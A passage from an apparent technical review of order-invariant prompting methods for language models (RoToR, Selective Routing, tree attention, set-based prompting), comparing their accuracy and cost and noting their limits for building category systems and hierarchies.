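RoToR lets a model use all the other items when it processes each one, without revealing the order in which they arrived. It first sorts the items by a fixed rule, for example alphabetically. If the sorted list is A, B, C, D, the software assigns positions as if the list were B, C, D, A when the model processes A, and C, D, A, B when it processes B. Each item is last in its own version of the list, so the causal mask lets the model use all the others. For the text after the list, the order is always A, B, C, D. The model needs no further training because the position numbers look much more like those of ordinary text.

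RoToR did better than the unmodified Llama in the document test, but it did not always improve results. With Qwen1.5-4B and 30 documents, it scored about 45%, while the unmodified model averaged 47%.

RoToR also did slightly worse on MMLU, averaging 62.8% over the reorderings against 65.5% for the ordinary model. Some MMLU questions have options such as "None of the above", whose meaning depends on their position. The study's remedy, Selective Routing, runs both models and keeps the more confident answer after adding 0.2 to the ordinary model's confidence. For example, if the ordinary model gives its answer a probability of 0.55 and RoToR gives a different answer 0.70, the method keeps the ordinary model's answer because its adjusted score is 0.75.

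Selective Routing restored average accuracy to 65.7%, but it no longer guarantees the same output for every order, because one of the two answers it chooses between still depends on the order. Its accuracy varied across reorderings with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary model. It recovers accuracy on mixed questions more than it reduces order sensitivity. The two versions make different mistakes, so a better way of choosing between them could help, and a perfect choice would have reached 72.7%.

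### Tree attention

Decision models suit the set layout well because they score options rather than write text. Tree attention treats the shared text as a trunk and each option as a separate branch, using the same mask and shared positions as set-based prompting. A final token then scores the options using all the branches. Liu and colleagues compared tree attention with separate encoding, which processes each option without the question or the other options.

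| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9% | 10.4 points |
| Separate encoding | 60.5% | 0 |
| Tree attention, added to the finished baseline | 66.8% | 0 |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 |

Separate encoding lost 7.4 points because an option often means little without its question. On questions of the form "Which of these is not…", it was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the baseline. On banking requests, where the options are short names for what customers want, it did slightly better than the baseline, so the loss depends on the task.

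Models trained with tree attention did no worse than the baseline on average and stayed within a point of it on every dataset. Without retraining, tree attention lost only 1.1 points. It needs one model call, while order ensembles need several. For a question with 151 options, the median response took 44 ms, compared with 41 ms for the baseline. With long texts, it took 598 ms, compared with 413 ms. These results come from one family of base models and one way of training.

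A large order-sensitive model can be more reliable than a smaller invariant one. The team's 4-billion-parameter model with tree attention answered 74.3% of questions correctly in any order, while Mammoth 27B, which is order-sensitive, answered 82.2% correctly in every tested order. Tree attention did better on this measure among models of similar size. The best competitor, d3-mini, averaged 78.9% accuracy but answered only 72.7% of questions correctly in every order.

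### What the guarantee leaves out

In the set layout, the model cannot compare the items while reading them. If a codebook contains "threaten force" and "other hostile acts", the second category can be fully understood only in relation to the first, and the model has to make that comparison in the tokens that follow the list. The tree attention results suggest that this does little harm when the model is choosing one option. Grouping 50 papers, however, consists almost entirely of comparisons, and the model would have to make all of them while writing. RoToR avoids this limit but uses a more complicated position scheme.

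An order-invariant model still has to write a hierarchy as a sequence. If the input order doesn't change the probability of any next token, it doesn't change the probability of the whole text either. With greedy decoding and exact arithmetic, the model would therefore write the same tree for every arrangement of the documents. It would still commit to its first category, which would always be the same one but might not be a good start. With sampling, two runs could still begin with different categories and end in different trees.

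The guarantee also applies only within a single prompt. In TopicGPT, document order affects the output through the sequence of calls, which a mask inside a call can't prevent. The same is true of systems that work in batches, since the order determines which items share a batch. An invariant model would help most in the assignment step, where each call chooses one category from a finished list, which is the case tree attention covers.

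Nested lists are a further gap. McIlroy-Young and colleagues studied prompts with one unordered list and left nested lists to future work, and RoToR has the same restriction. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) comes closer to handling them. It treats a request as a tree, with a shared text, several questions about it and the options under each question. It hides the questions from one another, and likewise the options. In principle, the same rule could handle a codebook in which each category has subcodes. But *Maya a1*, which also removed order effects by processing options in parallel, did not test hierarchical options or lists of more than 12 options.

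Most people who build category systems cannot use these methods on the strongest models, because company services usually don't give access to the mask, the position numbers or the weights. Those who run open models can make the changes themselves, although models without standard attention layers need their own version. Two released decision models, Von and bev-decider, already use tree attention.

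The tests of these methods nearly all ask for a single answer.

| Method | Guarantees the same output? | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted copies | No | Choosing options, sentiment, mathematics, questions about documents |
| DGAO | No | Sentiment, mathematics, questions about documents |
| PEARL | No | Learning linear functions from examples, following written instructions |
| Set-based prompting | Yes, for items without labels | Choosing options, sentiment, finding a fact in ten documents |
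| Set-LLM | Yes, at 32-bit precision | Choosing options |
| RoToR | Yes, but not with Selective Routing | Questions about documents and lists of facts, choosing options |
| Tree attention | Yes | Choosing options, including actions on websites |

The one exception is Wang, Ren and Wilson's experiment on grouping data points, where training on permuted copies made little difference. None of the designs that guarantee order invariance seems to have a published test on building groups, topic lists or hierarchies.

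Extending the training methods to such outputs would require a different reward, because DGAO scores an answer as right or wrong, and a category system may be one of several good ones. Developers could reward a grouping for its ARI with a human-made reference. Rewarding only agreement between orders would not work, because a model could score perfectly by putting every item in one group.
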